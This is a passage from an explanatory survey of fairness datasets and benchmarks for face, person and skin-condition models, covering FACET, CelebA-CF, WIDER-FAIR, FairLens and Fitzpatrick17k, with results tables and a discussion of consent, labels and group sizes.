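FACET, one of two test sets Meta published in 2023, has about 32,000 pictures of 50,000 people and tests how well models classify, find and outline people. Reviewers hired by Meta labelled each person's apparent gender, age group, skin tone and activity, such as playing a guitar. The people in the pictures did not consent.

Casual Conversations v2 has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries, all of whom agreed to take part. They reported their own age, gender, language and any disability, while annotators labelled skin tone and voice. Researchers can use the recordings to test speech software as well as face analysis. But most show only someone's head and shoulders, indoors and facing the camera, and none were recorded in Africa or Europe.

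FACET has larger groups than FHIBE. When grouped by gender and age, the median group has 2,070 pictures, though the smallest has three. About half of FACET's pictures come from Europe and under 3% from Africa, almost the reverse of FHIBE.

Xiang and colleagues found that models for detecting people did better on lighter skin in FACET and on darker skin in FHIBE. For one of these models, accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible, and the difference by skin tone was not significant among FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body. That set of pictures was smaller, however, so the test could have missed a modest difference. A developer who used only one of the two datasets could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group needed help.

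### Changing the sex of a face

Comparing groups means comparing different people, who also differ in hair, clothes and age. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* introduces two datasets that avoid this problem, *CelebA-CF* and *LFW-CF*. Each pairs photographs with edited copies in which the same person appears to be of the other sex. If a classifier labels a woman blond in the original but not in the edited copy, the edit must have changed the prediction. A classifier satisfies counterfactual fairness if such edits never change its predictions.

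The researchers made the pairs with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions. Five people then compared the two pictures in each pair, checking features such as the jawline, facial hair and Adam's apple. The researchers kept a pair only if at least three of the five approved it, which left 230 of 720 for CelebA and 144 of 632 for LFW. Five other people checked the remaining pairs. In CelebA-CF, they judged that the sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the pairs, and that hair colour and smile were preserved in 96.0% on average.

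The researchers trained classifiers to recognise blond hair and measured both kinds of fairness. They took the equalized-odds gap from CelebA's ordinary test set.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers changed by the edit | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| Adding edited faces to the training set | 95.4% | 4.7% | 44.7 points |
| Penalising different answers within a pair | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points |
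| SenSeI | 95.3% | 8.0% | 52.3 points |
| LASSI | 91.1% | 9.7% | 31.8 points |

SenSeI and LASSI are methods that make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in a sensitive attribute. The penalty cut the number of changed answers from about 24 in 230 to about six, but the gap between men and women grew by 3.9 points. That increase may be chance, since it corresponds to only about seven of the 180 blond men in the test set.

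The paper's explanation is that men and women also differ in features that the edit doesn't change. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of blond people with long hair and 40% of those with short hair, whatever their sex. Changing the sex but not the hair would never change its answer. But if 90% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, the classifier recognises 76% of the women and 44% of the men, a gap of 32 points.

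The paper proves a limit on such gaps. Write v for the visible part of the face that shows the target, such as hair colour, and g for the visible part that shows the other feature, such as hair length. If sex does not itself cause that feature, a counterfactually fair classifier satisfies:

$$\big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid \text{woman}, y) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid \text{man}, y)\big| \le \sum_{v} P(v \mid y)\, \max_{g,\,g'} \big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid v, g) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid v, g')\big|$$

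In the example, the right-hand side is 40 points, the difference between long and short hair. A classifier that ignored hair length would have no gap. The researchers therefore trained classifiers to be consistent within pairs and less sensitive to features such as hair length, and report that this improved both kinds of fairness.

These datasets inherit several limits from CelebA and LFW. They show people who never agreed to have their images used this way, and they treat sex as binary. Many women in CelebA and LFW wear makeup, which the editing software tended to remove when it made a face more masculine. The researchers told the checkers to accept these edits, so a change in a model's answer may be due to the makeup rather than the shape of the face. The filtering also favours faces that the software edits easily.

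### New labels on old pictures

Other teams have added labels to existing pictures. Face4FairShifts, whose style-shift tests came up earlier, takes its photographs from CelebA and many of its paintings and sketches from a web search. Lin and colleagues hired 66 annotators to record 42 yes-or-no labels for each picture. Each label draws on three opinions, which is a clear improvement on CelebA. However, extra opinions help little with one of the 15 attributes, "appearance", which is apparently a successor to CelebA's "attractive". The annotators also had to assign a race and a gender to cartoon characters, and these labels cannot be checked against self-reports.

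WIDER-FAIR has a less objectionable task, finding the faces in a picture without judging anything about them. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, added labels for perceived ethnicity and sex to 16,256 images from WIDER FACE, a standard collection for face detection. The detector they trained on these images missed more faces of Black people than of others. Leaving Black people out of the training set widened the disparities more than leaving out any other ethnic group.

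Moussi and colleagues stress that one person did all the labelling. They checked the labels with face-comparison software, which rated faces with the same label as similar. As with CelebA's "Male" label, this is evidence that the labels are consistent, but not that they are accurate. They also discarded every image containing a face that the annotator could not classify, or whose ethnicity was not Asian, Black, Indian or White. The dataset therefore leaves out many of the people whom such categories fit worst, and about 71% of what remains is labelled White. The smallest group by ethnicity and sex still has 609 entries, more than three times the number of blond men in CelebA's test set.

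### When "cannot tell" is the right answer

Every CelebA label is a yes or a no, whereas *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, rewards a model for declining to judge on some questions. It uses 1,505 faces from UTKFace and 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions ask for something a face cannot show, such as whether the person is a nurse or a doctor, and the correct answer is "cannot tell". Others supply evidence that the model should follow, for instance that a candidate meets all the requirements, so a model that always declined would fail them.

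Khazaie and colleagues call an answer sound if it follows this rule. They also measured how often models gave harmful answers, such as "suspect", for different groups, and how often models assigned a role or status that the picture could not support.

| Model | Sound answers | Largest group gap in harmful answers | Unsupported answers | Largest group gap in unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
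| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 0.4 points | 5.4% | 7.1 points |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 0.3 points | 7.8% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 2.0 points | 13.1% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 0.2 points | 6.9% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 1.2 points | 31.9% | 8.1 points |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 2.1 points | 30.6% | 2.7 points |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 4.0 points | 82.2% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 6.2 points | 99.0% | 0.7 points |

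Llama 3.2 Vision had the smallest gap between groups in unsupported answers because it almost never declined to answer, whichever group was shown. Ranking the models by this gap alone would have put it first and Ovis2.5, the soundest model, fifth. GPT-5.2 rarely made unsupported judgements, so most of its unsound answers must have come from questions that did supply evidence. Perhaps it declined to answer these despite the evidence.

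A small gap between groups in the rate of harmful answers can also be misleading. If a model labels 0.1% of one group and 0.5% of another as suspects, the gap is only 0.4 percentage points, but the second group gets the label five times as often.

FairLens inherits UTKFace's binary gender labels and its broad racial categories, including "Other", which has only 83 pictures. Its free-text scores also depend on which answers another language model classifies as biased. By that measure, GPT-5.2 gave biased answers 1.8% of the time and CogVLM 21.9%. Developers have released stronger models since the test.

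Some benchmarks use generated images instead of photographs of real people. *Melange* (2026) has 126,400 images covering 12,640 scenarios. When the models it tested gave a biased answer, it matched human stereotypes about three-quarters of the time. Generated faces raise fewer privacy problems, but Khazaie and colleagues chose real ones because image generators can introduce their own biases.

### Medical images

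In medicine, the task itself matters to the people in the pictures. A program that misses melanoma more often on dark skin can lead to deaths, so explaining why the gap is unfair doesn't require a hypothetical use such as hiring. Tan and colleagues included two datasets of skin conditions, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, in NH-Fair.

HAM10000 contains about 10,000 close-up images of moles and similar skin marks. More than half of the diagnoses were confirmed by examining tissue in a laboratory, so many of the labels are facts about the patient, whereas attractiveness labels are matters of opinion. The images come from Austria and Australia and show mostly light-skinned patients, so fairness studies using HAM10000 usually compare patients by age or sex rather than skin tone.

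Fitzpatrick17k allows comparisons by skin type, but its labels are weaker. It has 16,577 pictures of 114 skin conditions from two online medical atlases. The diagnoses come from the atlases, and annotators judged skin type from the pictures. The two lightest skin types have 7,755 pictures, and the two darkest have 2,168. Only 635 pictures show the darkest type, an average of fewer than six per condition.

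Label errors are harder to find in medical pictures than in photos labeled for smiling, because computer scientists usually cannot check a diagnosis. A team that uses medical pictures therefore needs a dermatologist, but has little reason to hire one if it only wants a quick comparison of training methods. Success on skin conditions also would not show that a method works on faces.

### Why method papers still turn to CelebA

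The table compares the main options. The smallest group listed for FHIBE, FACET and Casual Conversations v2 is a combination of gender or pronouns, age and skin tone.

| Dataset | Consent | Source of the labels | Smallest group | Tasks | Training allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | No | Paid annotators | 180 test pictures (blond men) | Facial attributes | Yes, for non-commercial research |
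| FHIBE | Yes, with a right to withdraw | Mostly the people shown | 1 picture | Eight vision tasks; questions about pictures | Only for tools against bias (2025 rules) |
| FACET | No | Hired reviewers | 1 picture | Classifying, finding and outlining people | Made for testing |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Yes | The people shown; annotators for skin tone and voice | 1 video | Face analysis and speech | Made for testing |
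| CelebA-CF | No | CelebA's labels; human checks of the edits | 230 pairs in total | Effect of perceived sex on an answer | Made for testing |
| Face4FairShifts | No | At least three annotators per picture | Varies by style and label | Facial attributes in four styles | Yes, its makers train on it |
| WIDER-FAIR | No | One annotator | 609 | Finding faces | Yes, its makers train on it |
| FairLens | No | UTKFace's labels | 83 pictures ("Other") | Questions about hiring, law and healthcare | Made for testing |
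| Fitzpatrick17k | Unclear | Medical atlases; annotators for skin type | 635 pictures (darkest skin) | Recognising skin conditions | Yes, for research |

Most bias mitigation methods need thousands of labelled training pictures, which rules out most of the consent-based datasets. Sony's exception for tools against bias might allow FHIBE to be used for training a mitigation method, but FHIBE is only about 6% as large as CelebA's training set. Correcting CelebA's labels would keep its size but not solve the problem of consent. Waterbirds avoids that problem only because it has pictures of birds instead of people.

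Consent also makes a dataset less stable. If people withdraw from Sony's dataset, Sony replaces their pictures, while CelebA's pictures stay the same partly because nobody asked the celebrities for consent. After replacements, results from different years may no longer be comparable, and researchers who want to repeat an old experiment exactly would need the deleted version.

A team could compromise by training on CelebA and testing on FHIBE, but the two have few labels in common. FHIBE has labels for hair colour and facial hair but not for "smiling" or "attractive". Blond hair is the obvious shared label to test, but 85% of FHIBE's pictures come from Africa, Asia and Oceania, so it probably has even fewer blond men than CelebA's test set.
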